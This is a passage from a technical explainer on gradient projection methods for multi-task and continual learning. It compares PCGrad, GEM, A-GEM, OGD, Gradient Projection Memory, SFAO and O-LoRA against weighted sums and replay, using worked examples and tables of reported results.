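Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods with the simplest weighted sum, in which every loss has a weight of 1. They ran all the methods with the same code and gave each one the usual techniques from single-task training: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; an ℓ2 penalty on large parameters; and early stopping. They tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each method.

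The table gives their results for PCGrad and the plain sum on held-out images, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Plain sum | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST (two overlaid digits), accuracy | 94.76 ± 0.44% | 94.79 ± 0.36% |
| CelebA (40 facial attributes), accuracy | 90.90 ± 0.08% | 90.93 ± 0.11% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes), accuracy of pixel labels | 91.96 ± 0.03% | 91.98 ± 0.09% |
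| Cityscapes, absolute depth error | 0.0130 ± 0.0002 | 0.0129 ± 0.0002 |

The intervals overlap in every row. PCGrad came closest to a clear win on another Cityscapes measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions, where it scored 70.25% against 70.12% and the two intervals barely touch. On CelebA, a method that draws the task weights at random at each step reached 90.99%, so the weights PCGrad computes from the gradients were no better there than random weights.

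The robot tasks matter more, because they were the strongest evidence for PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues believe that the plain sum did badly in the original experiments because Yu and colleagues had not normalised the rewards. Reward scales differ between tasks, and a task with large rewards can dominate the summed loss. Kurin and colleagues divided each task's rewards by their standard deviation, enlarged the store of past experience that the agent learns from, and penalised large parameters in the network that chooses actions. With these changes, no specialised method significantly outperformed the plain sum on either MT10 or MT50, though PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher. They suspect that PCGrad's reweighting reduces differences in reward scale, which normalisation does more directly.

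Kurin and colleagues also asked why the specialised methods had looked better before. They repeated the CelebA experiment without dropout or any penalty on large parameters. The plain sum overfitted earlier than the specialised methods, which behaved much as the plain sum does with an ℓ2 penalty. But the plain sum's best accuracy was comparable to theirs if training stopped in time. With the plain sum and most of the other methods, the training loss on each task also fell rapidly towards its minimum. Conflicting gradients were therefore not preventing the network from learning the tasks, and the difficulty was in generalising to new images.

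Kurin and colleagues suggest that PCGrad works mainly as a regulariser, although Yu and colleagues designed it to solve an optimisation problem, the tragic triad. They suggest it regularises because it can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum and because its random ordering adds noise. They offer this as only a partial explanation, and they don't rule out settings where the plain sum would do worse.

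They also found evidence against the idea that these methods help by removing conflict. GradDrop, one of the methods they tested, randomly discards entries of the task gradients based on whether their signs differ across tasks. A version that discarded entries without regard to sign performed almost identically on CelebA.

### Sweeping the weights

Xin and colleagues tested whether any of these methods can reach a trade-off between tasks that fixed weights cannot. They trained models to translate from English into two languages, French and one of Chinese, German or Romanian. They deliberately kept the models small, with three encoder and three decoder layers, so that the languages would compete for capacity, a condition that should favour the specialised methods.

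Xin and colleagues set the weights by choosing how much of the training data came from each language. If 30% of the examples are French, the French loss has an average weight of 0.3. For each pair, they tried nine sampling rates, from 10% to 90% French, and six learning rates. They used the resulting 54 models to find the best trade-offs available to a weighted sum, then checked whether PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods could improve on them.

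None of the methods beat a well-chosen weighted sum. With Chinese and German, each method's results fell on the curve that the sweep had already traced, apparently because the task weights barely changed during most of the training runs. Methods designed to adapt their weights therefore behaved almost like methods with fixed weights.

The Romanian pair was more informative because it had only about 600,000 Romanian examples against 41 million French ones. There was still a trade-off between the languages on the training data, but on held-out text a sampling split of about 30 to 70 was best for both. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights and generalised significantly worse. This counts against the view that they are good regularisers, because the results here depended most on regularising Romanian by the right amount.

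The two studies also differ over equal weights. On Cityscapes, the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times the loss for depth. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were still good enough. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the labelling task a weight below 0.2, and that the specialised methods did clearly worse than these trade-offs. Both studies agree that PCGrad has no reliable advantage, but the second gives more reason to tune the weights.

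Xin and colleagues think that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains in earlier papers. One researcher might try learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while another tries 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such grids of learning rates and recorded the best result from each. The standard deviation of these best results was six to seven times that from rerunning one setting with different random seeds. An improvement can therefore come from the choice of grid even when the error bars over several seeds are small.

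In published results on CelebA, the weighted sum and PCGrad are almost level within each paper, but PCGrad's average error varies by 1.3 percentage points from one paper to another. The paper that introduced GradDrop reports an average error of 8.71% for the weighted sum and 8.72% for PCGrad. The paper that introduced IMTL, another specialised method, reports 9.99% and 10.01%. Xin and colleagues got 9.23% and 9.35%.

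Some of this variation arises because some papers report error on test images and others on validation images, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Xin and colleagues got a lower error for PCGrad on the validation images, 8.89%, than on the test images. Kurin and colleagues list the original PCGrad paper among several that reported validation results, so its figure of 8.69% is probably lower than its test error would be and should not be compared with test results from other papers.

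### How often do language-model gradients conflict?

PCGrad changes the update only when gradients conflict. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens when a language model learns from a mixture of sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text, including books, news and Wikipedia. The cosine similarity between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 for the different languages and was mostly positive for the English sources. In both cases it started high and declined during training. They also tried PCGrad on a 270-million-parameter model trained on English and Hindi, where it did about as well as simply mixing the data.

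A cosine of −0.1 is a very mild conflict. With two tasks, a step against the plain sum raises task 2's loss only if ‖g₂‖² + ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is negative, which is the same as

−cos(g₁, g₂) > ‖g₂‖ / ‖g₁‖

At a cosine of −0.1, task 1's gradient would have to be more than ten times as long as task 2's for the summed step to harm task 2. Khosrowshahli and colleagues point out that a negative inner product between two gradients does not by itself make the summed step harmful, but PCGrad projects whenever the inner product is negative.

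This also helps explain a result that seems to contradict Li and colleagues. *MTV* (2026) trained an image model on several objectives at once, such as matching pictures to text and estimating depth. The average cosine between gradients was positive for every pair of objectives it reports, between 0.14 and 0.27, but the gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of batches. The longer gradient in each pair was typically less than twice as long as the shorter, and summing gradients that close in length harms one of the objectives only when their cosine is below about −0.5. Adding objectives produced no clear trade-offs on the benchmarks.

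Other studies from 2026 find little conflict for projection to remove in later stages of training. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to a model that both interprets and generates images. The gradients of the two tasks were nearly perpendicular, so PCGrad gave almost the same update as adding them. It also did not reduce the large difference between the gradients' lengths. All the methods compared scored within 0.2 points of one another on how well the generated images matched their descriptions.

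*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why different tasks' gradients might be nearly perpendicular in reinforcement learning. It treats the gradient for each sampled answer as the sum of a direction common to all tasks and a part specific to that answer. Supervised fine-tuning averages these gradients, which preserves the common direction, so the cosine between the tasks' gradients stays positive. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by how much better or worse it scored than the others in its group. Those weights sum to zero, so the common direction cancels and the tasks' gradients overlap little. The argument assumes that such a common direction exists.

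*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trained language models on several wordings of the same task. The cosines between the wordings' gradients were always positive and fairly high, although many individual parameters received gradients of opposite sign. The study also trained several competitive baselines and found evidence similar to that of Kurin et al. and Xin et al.

However, Li and colleagues measured models that are small by current standards, and a cosine computed over the whole network can hide steady conflict within particular modules. They also measured conflict between parts of one pre-training mixture, but new fine-tuning data may conflict more strongly with a model's existing abilities.

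### What fixed weights can miss

If the losses are convex, no method can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Any minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, and when the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

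Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a balanced solution whatever the weights. Suppose a network has only three possible settings, and their losses on two tasks are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are Pareto optimal. With a weight of w on the first task and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced setting. In a real network, some weighted sum may have zero gradient at such a balanced point. But the point is not a minimum of that sum, and training tends to move away from it.

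In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that a weighted sum of losses can miss part of the Pareto front even in a very simple network. They studied a linear network with one layer shared by all the tasks and a separate output for each. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, and training with any positive weights will reach that solution. The same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough. When the linear network has fewer shared units than tasks, the tasks compete. They analysed the two extremes of this case, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks, and found that weighted sums generally miss part of the front.

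For a single shared unit, they show that fixed weights are enough if and only if you can flip the signs of some of the tasks' best linear predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, so in this model fixed weights can fall short only with three or more. For randomly chosen tasks, the probability that the condition holds shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

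They tested the theory on data from a robot, using a network with one shared unit to predict three torques. Nearly all of 100,000 random choices of weights produced solutions that did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle of the Pareto front that the weighted sums had missed.

This is a limitation of fixed weights, but it is weaker support for PCGrad. Hu, Xian and colleagues tested MGDA and a variant of it, and they don't endorse any particular method. PCGrad can stop at many points on the front, and nothing in their theory implies that it will stop at a balanced one. They argue that the guarantee for convex losses cannot explain why fixed weights did so well in deep networks, which still needs a separate theory. They also say that they are not trying to refute the experiments of Xin and colleagues.

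They also describe a way round the limitation, which is to train two networks with different weights and choose between them at random for each input. In the example above, choosing between the first and third settings with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.5 on each task, lower than the balanced setting's 0.6. This helps only if average performance is what matters, since each answer still comes from a network that favours one task.

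Methods that use separate gradients sometimes perform much better. Khosrowshahli and colleagues trained a model to modify molecules under three criteria, and multi-objective reinforcement learning raised the share that met all three from 23.5% to 54.1%. In their image-classification tests, which treated each class as an objective, most of the gain came from giving the classes equal fixed weights. They did not test PCGrad in either case.

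### Finding good weights

The more practical objection to fixed weights is that someone has to find them. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each pair of languages. They describe this kind of grid search as prohibitively expensive, and the search grows quickly with the number of tasks. PCGrad needs only one run, although computing a gradient for each task makes that run slower. It produces a single trade-off that depends on the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, which may have little to do with how much the developer cares about each task.

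Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) show in *AutoScale* how much the search for weights can matter. They trained a network on three Cityscapes tasks and compared it with separate networks for each task. With equal weights the shared network was 10.6% worse on average, and with the best of 20 sets of weights it was 1.4% better. GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training, was 12.1% worse. Choosing the best of 20 attempts favors the searched weights, but is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap also suggests that the success of equal weights in the experiments by Kurin and colleagues does not carry over to every network and set of tasks.

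Yang and colleagues then looked for what good weights have in common. Across 19 sets of weights, the better ones made the tasks' weighted gradients similar in length. The cosine between gradients did not help identify good weights, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change the direction of its gradient. Their method, AutoScale, adjusts the weights towards this balance during the first part of training, then fixes them for the rest. They report that it does better than existing multi-task methods on several datasets, without a separate search for weights.

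For language models, Li and colleagues adjust the mixture of training data instead. Every thousand steps, their method increases the share of sources with large gradients and reduces the share of those with noisy gradients. On the six kinds of English text, this raised average accuracy on question-answering tests from 46.4% with equal shares to 47.6%. In a model trained on English, Hindi and German, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.1 to 9.5 for English but raised it from 9.3 to 13.9 for German. A variant that gives more weight to the sources with the highest loss avoided most of the damage to German, so developers still have to decide how much each task should count, even with an automatic method.

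## How is projection used when tasks are learned one after another?

When tasks arrive one after another, projection alters only the new task's gradient, because training on the old tasks has finished. The old data is usually gone, so each method stores some information about it. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) and its successor A-GEM keep a few old examples. Orthogonal Gradient Descent keeps gradients computed from old examples, and Gradient Projection Memory keeps a summary of the inputs that each layer received. GEM and A-GEM block only updates that would harm performance on old tasks, whereas the other two block any update that would change how the network responds to old inputs.

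### GEM: a constraint for every old task

GEM keeps a small memory for each old task, containing the last examples the network saw from it. While the network learns a new task, the loss on each memory may fall but may not rise above its value at the end of the previous task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose this constraint over two simpler uses of the stored examples. Training on them alongside the new data would, they argue, overfit to the few that remain, and holding the network's outputs on them fixed would prevent later learning from improving the old tasks.

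Checking this directly would require a copy of the old network. GEM avoids that by checking each step. Let g be the new task's gradient and gₖ the gradient, at the current parameters, of the loss on old task k's memory. If ⟨g, gₖ⟩ is zero or positive for every old task, GEM uses g unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest vector that passes every test:

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

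This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has one unknown for each of the network's parameters, about 1.1 million in one of the original experiments, but a standard trick makes it much smaller. Attach a multiplier vₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint and set the derivative of ½‖g̃ − g‖² − Σₖ vₖ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ to zero. The solution must then have the form

g̃ = g + Σₖ vₖgₖ

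Only the multipliers remain unknown, and there is one for each old task. Substituting this form back in gives the dual problem. If the rows of a matrix G are the old tasks' gradients, the dual is

minimise ½vᵀGGᵀv + (Gg)ᵀv over all v ≥ 0

With twenty tasks, GEM's dual problem has at most 19 unknowns, the multipliers on its constraints. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define G, the matrix of old-task gradients, with a minus sign that would reverse the constraints. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026) gives the correct version. The multipliers are weights on the old losses, so GEM also amounts to reweighting.

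For example, suppose two old tasks have the gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the new gradient is (−1, 2, 1). Its inner products with the old gradients are −1 and 1, so a plain step would harm old task 1 and help old task 2. GEM's multipliers are 1 and 0, so its update is (0, 2, 1). A step against this update leaves old task 1's loss unchanged and lowers old task 2's loss by 2η.

On the twenty tasks with rotated digits, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass per task, compared with 0.53 for ordinary sequential training and 0.83 for training on shuffled data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also measured backward transfer, the average change in a task's accuracy between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. GEM's backward transfer was +0.05, so learning later rotations improved accuracy on earlier ones. These tasks are closely related, which makes transfer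 easier. After five passes per task, accuracy was 0.89 and backward transfer was −0.02. On twenty tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 images stored in memory to 65.4% with 5,120.

### A-GEM: one constraint for the average

GEM computes a gradient for every old task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces all of them with one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks and computes its gradient, g_ref, which estimates their average gradient. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, A-GEM projects g away from g_ref in the usual way:

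g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

This is GEM's solution with only one constraint. The update must have the form g + v·g_ref, and the smallest multiplier v that removes the conflict is −⟨g, g_ref⟩/‖g_ref‖².

Because A-GEM checks only the average of the old gradients, it can accept a step that harms one old task. In the example above, the average of the two old gradients is (1, ½, 0), and its inner product with (−1, 2, 1) is zero. A-GEM therefore accepts the new gradient unchanged, which raises old task 1's loss by η and lowers old task 2's by η. GEM would have prevented the rise, but it can also block steps that would lower the average loss. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated, GEM had to alter the gradient at almost every step, while the share of steps that A-GEM altered levelled off at a much lower value.

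Chaudhry and colleagues tested both methods on a sequence of 17 tasks, each with five CIFAR-100 classes and a single pass over the data. A-GEM reached 62.3% accuracy and GEM 61.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Ordinary sequential training reached 42.9%, and training on all the tasks together reached 68.3%. They describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but in their timings it was about 12 times faster on this benchmark and 7 times faster on handwritten digits.

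GEM's stronger guarantee applied mostly to the stored examples. On the stored images, the worst-affected task lost 5 percentage points of accuracy with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images, the losses were 14 and 15 points. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried checking one randomly chosen old task at each step instead of the average, and accuracy fell to 56.2%.

Replay trains on stored old examples at every step, while A-GEM stores the same kind of data but uses it to check for conflict. When there is no conflict, A-GEM takes exactly the step it would have taken without the old examples. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes this as choosing weights for the new loss and the replay loss, with the replay loss given a weight of zero when there is no conflict. The table compares A-GEM with replay that gives both losses a weight of 1, when the old examples' gradient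 is (0, 1).

| New task's gradient | A-GEM's update | Replay's update | Old loss under A-GEM | Old loss under replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), no conflict | (4, 3) | (4, 4) | −3η | −4η |
| (4, −3), conflict | (4, 0) | (4, −2) | 0 | +2η |

A-GEM protects the old task better on the conflicting step, but replay can recover lost accuracy over many steps. If the old loss rises, its gradient usually grows and has more influence on the sum. A-GEM's projection depends only on the direction of g_ref, not its length, and only cancels new harm, so it does little to recover accuracy already lost. In later experiments by Saha, Garg and Roy, who developed Gradient Projection Memory, replay beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks with memories of about the same size, including by 71.7% to 64.0% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks.

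Tekmen and colleagues applied these constraints to the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2, training only LoRA adapters. The constraints carry over because, by the chain rule, the inner product of an old task's adapter gradient with a small adapter step gives the same first-order change in the old task's loss as the corresponding calculation with all the weights. They also approximated the solution to GEM's dual problem with a few steps of gradient descent on the multipliers, starting from the previous training step's solution and resetting any negative multiplier to zero.

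In each of their three tasks, the model sorted news articles into four categories, and the mix of categories differed between tasks. GEM reached 77.45% accuracy, the approximate version 77.41% and A-GEM 76.01%. The approximation cut the average time for a projection from 1.96 seconds to about 0.002 seconds. Accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the experiment doesn't show which method is most accurate. It also included no run without constraints, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the constraints prevented.

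### Orthogonal Gradient Descent: stored output gradients

GEM and A-GEM need old examples, which privacy rules may forbid keeping. Farajtabar and colleagues instead store gradients of the network's outputs. In a classifier, these outputs are the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into a probability for each class. Their gradients stay informative even when the loss gradient on a well-learned example has shrunk almost to zero.

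The method, known as OGD, works as follows.

1. Train on the first task in the ordinary way.
2. Take a sample of its examples. For each one, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit at the final parameters.
3. Make these gradients perpendicular to one another with the Gram–Schmidt procedure and store them.
4. While training on the next task, subtract from each new gradient its components along all the stored vectors. Then add vectors for that task to the store and continue.

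OGD projects regardless of the sign of the inner product. A loss gradient shows which updates lower the loss, so a method can let those through. A logit's gradient shows how to raise or lower a score but not which is better, and OGD is designed to keep the score unchanged. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) describes this as a guarantee about behaviour, since the protected outputs stay the same to first order.

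The guarantee depends on two approximations. First, OGD can't recompute the output gradients once the old data is gone, so it keeps using those from the end of the old task even as the parameters move away. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a network with many spare parameters has a good solution for both tasks close to the old one. They confirm that OGD does worse with large learning rates, which move the network further from the old solution. Second, OGD protects only the correct class's logit for each example, so an update could still raise the score of a wrong class. In their tests, however, this worked slightly better than protecting every logit or the average of the logits.

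OGD's best result was on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, with a separate output layer for each task. After the last task, OGD was between 98.0% and 99.5% accurate on every task, close to a network trained on all of them together. Ordinary sequential training ranged from 88.2% to 99.4%, and A-GEM from 86.5% to 99.3%. On five tasks with scrambled pixels, OGD was only about as accurate as A-GEM. All the methods did badly when the tasks were very different, such as when digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

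OGD's store of gradients grows with every task. *FOGO* (2026) treats this as OGD's key limitation and instead uses random projections to compress each layer's updates while roughly preserving the distances between them. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) redefines perpendicularity by weighting the inner product by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to changes in its parameters. The ordinary inner product treats all parameters alike, although a small change to one may alter the predictions much more than the same change to another.

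### Gradient Projection Memory: protecting each layer's inputs

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) stores neither examples nor gradients. It uses a fact about linear layers, which make up most of a typical network. Such a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give z = Wx. Let δ be the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ, so the whole gradient is

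∇_W L = δxᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the input. For a batch of examples, the gradient is a sum of such matrices, so each row is a linear combination of the inputs in the batch. A method can therefore protect old behaviour by working with the layer's inputs, each of which has far fewer entries than the gradient.

Let the columns of M be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the old inputs, and replace a new gradient D with D(I − MMᵀ). The proof that this protects the layer takes two lines:

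- For any old input x, MMᵀx = x, so D(I − MMᵀ)x = D(x − x) = 0.
- Therefore (W − ηD(I − MMᵀ))x = Wx, and the layer's output for x stays the same.

The proof uses no first-order approximation, so it holds for a step of any size and for any number of steps.

For example, suppose a 2×2 layer has a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The old task's only input is (1, 0), for which the layer outputs (1, 0). The new task has the input (1, 1) and the target (1, 2), but the layer outputs (3, 1). With a squared-error loss, δ is the output minus the target, (2, −1), and the gradient has rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1). M is the single column (1, 0), so the projection sets the gradient's first column to zero and leaves rows (0, 2) and (0, −1). The table shows one step with the original gradient and one with the projected gradient, both with η = 0.5.

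| | Rows of W | Output for old input (1, 0) | Output for new input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| After an ordinary step | (0, 1), (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 2) |
| After a projected step | (1, 1), (0, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (2, 1.5) |

The ordinary step reaches the new target but changes the old output. The projected step leaves the old output unchanged and moves the new output halfway to its target. With η = 1, the projected step would reach the target exactly. If the new input had been (2, 0), which is parallel to the old input, the projected gradient would have been zero and the layer could not have learned the new task.

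The argument extends to a whole network. If the first layer's outputs for an old input stay the same, so do the second layer's inputs, and so on to the end. This holds only if nothing else changes the outputs, so Saha and colleagues use no bias terms, keep the normalisation parameters fixed after the first task, and usually give each task its own final classifier. For a convolutional layer, they treat the image patches it processes as its inputs, so the same projection works.

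Old inputs usually span nearly all directions, so protecting them exactly would leave almost no room to learn. Instead, the method passes a random sample of examples through the network after each task and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much of the inputs' total squared length they account for, and the method stores just enough of the top ones to reach a threshold, such as 95% or 99%. After each later task, it first removes the part of the new inputs that the stored directions already cover, then adds only the directions still needed to reach the threshold. A higher threshold protects old tasks better but leaves less freedom for new ones.

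On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Gradient Projection Memory reached an average accuracy of 72.5% with no measurable forgetting. Replay reached 71.7% but lost 6 points on earlier tasks, and joint training on all the tasks at once reached 79.6%. Since the network trained with Gradient Projection Memory forgot almost nothing, its gap of about seven points to joint training means it learned the tasks less well in the first place. In these tests, the network also received a label showing which task each image came from. Saha and colleagues found that a method using replay did better than theirs when the network didn't have this label.

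### Blocking harm or blocking all change

The table uses the earlier example, in which the two old tasks have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the new task has gradient (−1, 2, 1). To keep the comparison simple, the last row shows the new gradient after removing its component in the span of the old loss gradients, although OGD would use output gradients.

| Step against | New task's loss | Old task 1's loss | Old task 2's loss |
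|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2, 1), no projection (also A-GEM) | −6η | +η | −η |
| (0, 2, 1), GEM | −5η | 0 | −2η |
| (0, 0, 1), full orthogonality | −η | 0 | 0 |

GEM keeps most of the new task's progress and also improves old task 2, while full orthogonality gives up most of that progress and doesn't improve old task 2 at all. Singh and colleagues write both rules as the same minimisation with different constraints. GEM requires ⟨gₖ, g̃⟩ ≥ 0, and full orthogonality requires ⟨gₖ, g̃⟩ = 0.

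An equality constraint removes a dimension from the allowed updates each time the network has to protect a new input direction. In the 2×2 layer, protecting the new task's input as well would make M span the whole plane, so I − MMᵀ would be zero and the layer could no longer learn. After Saha and colleagues trained a network on five dissimilar image datasets, their method had ruled out 78% of the gradient space. Accuracy was still 91.2%, against 91.5% for joint training, but they acknowledge that a network of fixed size will eventually run out of room. Similar tasks use up the space more slowly because their inputs share directions.

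OGD uses up directions more slowly, because each stored gradient removes only one direction from the space of all parameters, whereas forbidding one input direction in a layer with 100 outputs removes 100. In the network that Farajtabar and colleagues used, which has about 90,000 weights, even 1,000 stored gradients would rule out only about 1% of directions, though those may be the ones most useful for learning a related task.

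Each inequality rules out only half of the space, so GEM can usually still find an update. But additional inequalities can rule out more of the space. If two old tasks have exactly opposite gradients, an update that satisfies both constraints can't move along either gradient, just as under full orthogonality. Chaudhry and colleagues saw GEM correct its updates almost constantly, which suggests that the range of updates it can make without correction also shrinks as tasks accumulate.

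Full orthogonality also makes it hard to return to an old task. *Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* (2026) notes that earlier orthogonal methods could not relearn or adjust old tasks, and recomputes its projection from groups of inputs as training proceeds. However, full orthogonality can work without old examples. It needs only the directions to avoid, which it can store once, whereas a method that allows only helpful changes needs a loss gradient at the current parameters to identify them.

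*SLE-FNO* (Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani, 2026) compared the two approaches by training a network to predict the stress that blood flow puts on the wall of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The network learned from 160 simulations and then from three sets of eight, each with new shapes and flow rates. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Method | First task, after learning the second | Average over all four tasks at the end |
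|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.663 | 0.473 |
| OGD | 0.836 | 0.553 |
| GEM | 0.915 | 0.630 |
| Replay (two versions) | 0.894–0.898 | 0.813–0.824 |

On average, GEM led to less forgetting than OGD at every stage, but forgetting was heavy with both. By the end, the score on the first task had fallen from 0.985 to 0.754 with GEM and to 0.654 with OGD. Replay did much better with only 18 stored simulations. Elhadidy and colleagues describe OGD as removing one gradient per earlier task. If they ran it that way, their version protected far fewer directions than that of Farajtabar and colleagues, which could explain part of its poor result.

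### Selective projection

Singh and colleagues look for a middle course in their 2026 method, Selective Forgetting-Aware Optimization (SFAO). It keeps at most 200 past gradients and adds new ones only if they aren't redundant. At each step, and separately for each layer, it draws a random sample of the stored gradients and finds the largest cosine between any of them and the new gradient. The result determines the update:

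- If the largest cosine is above an upper threshold, the layer uses the new gradient unchanged.
- If it lies between the two thresholds, the layer projects the new gradient away from the whole span of the stored ones.
- If it is below the lower threshold, the layer skips the update.

In the experiments, the upper threshold was between 0.80 and 0.95 and the lower one was just below zero. SFAO can therefore let learning a new task improve an old one, as GEM does, but only when the new gradient closely matches a stored one. It makes most other new gradients fully orthogonal to the stored ones.

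The rule for accepting a gradient can accept a harmful one, because it tests only the largest cosine in the sample. Singh and colleagues argue that acceptance is safe because even the smallest cosine is then positive, but it can be negative. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the new gradient is (3, 1). Its cosine with the first is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts it. Its inner product with the second is −2, so the step harms whatever that gradient represents. Testing the smallest cosine would prevent this, at least for the gradients in the sample. The rule for skipping updates is also stricter than necessary, because a projected step would not have harmed the stored tasks to first order.

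The next table shows averages of the accuracies that Singh and colleagues report for each task after training on the whole sequence. Synaptic intelligence, an older method, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | OGD | SFAO | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 75.7% | 68.0% | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Permuted MNIST, 3 tasks | 80.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% | 94.3% |
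| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 13.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| Split TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 17.6% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 18.0% |

SFAO matched or beat OGD on three of the four benchmarks, and on the MNIST tasks it used at most about a tenth as much memory. Its clearest success was on TinyImageNet, where its accuracy was between 24% and 29% on every task, while OGD's ranged from 7.5% on the first task to 45.5% on the last. On Permuted MNIST, neither projection method did better than ordinary training, and synaptic intelligence far outperformed both on every benchmark except TinyImageNet.

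OGD's 68.0% on Split MNIST is also well below the 98% or more that Farajtabar and colleagues reported for every task. They gave each task its own output layer, while Singh and colleagues describe a single classifier. With a single classifier, training on new digits can lower the scores of old ones, so the network can fail on an old task by predicting a digit from a newer task.

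## What can be protected when a language model's pre-training data is unavailable?

Without the pre-training data, a developer can only protect a substitute for what the model learned from it. Researchers have tried three substitutes. Protecting the directions that earlier fine-tuning tasks used helps preserve performance on those tasks, but results on general abilities are mixed. Protecting the largest components of the model's own weight matrices produced small gains in the method's own tests. Using text that the model itself generates has the best reported results on general knowledge, but the method that does this also trains the model to stay close to the original, so projection may account for only part of those results.

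The methods for tasks in sequence all rely on something saved from the old task's data, but a developer who downloads a finished model has nothing saved from its pre-training data. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that pre-training covers so many kinds of text that even a developer who could recover some of its gradients would not know which ones to protect.

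Studies in this area measure two kinds of forgetting. One is the loss of earlier fine-tuning tasks, as when a model trained to sort news articles can no longer do so after it learns to sort product reviews. The other is the loss of general abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, that the model had before any fine-tuning. A method can prevent the first without preventing the second, and many papers report only the first.

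### Separate subspaces for successive tasks

OGD stores gradients that are as long as the model's whole list of parameters, which is impractical when there are billions of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed using old LoRA adapters as a stand-in for old gradients. Their method, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter. Write task t's adapter as BₜAₜ (the paper swaps the two letters). Everything the adapter adds to a layer's output is a combination of the columns of Bₜ. For each new task, O-LoRA freezes the old adapters and minimises

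L_new + λ Σᵢ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², summed over the earlier tasks i

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. The penalty is zero when every column of the new matrix is perpendicular to every column of the old ones. O-LoRA therefore encourages orthogonality but does not enforce it as a projection would.

The method relies on the hypothesis that the old adapters capture the old tasks' gradients. There is some reason to believe this, because LoRA starts with B at zero and, by the chain rule, each plain gradient step adds to B only combinations of the columns of the full weight matrix's gradient. But an adapter of rank 8 can hold at most eight such directions, and the gradient may have many more. Also, unlike Gradient Projection Memory, the penalty does not keep old outputs fixed. For an old input x, the new adapter still adds BₜAₜx to the layer's output, and the penalty only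 pushes this addition to be perpendicular to what the old adapters add.

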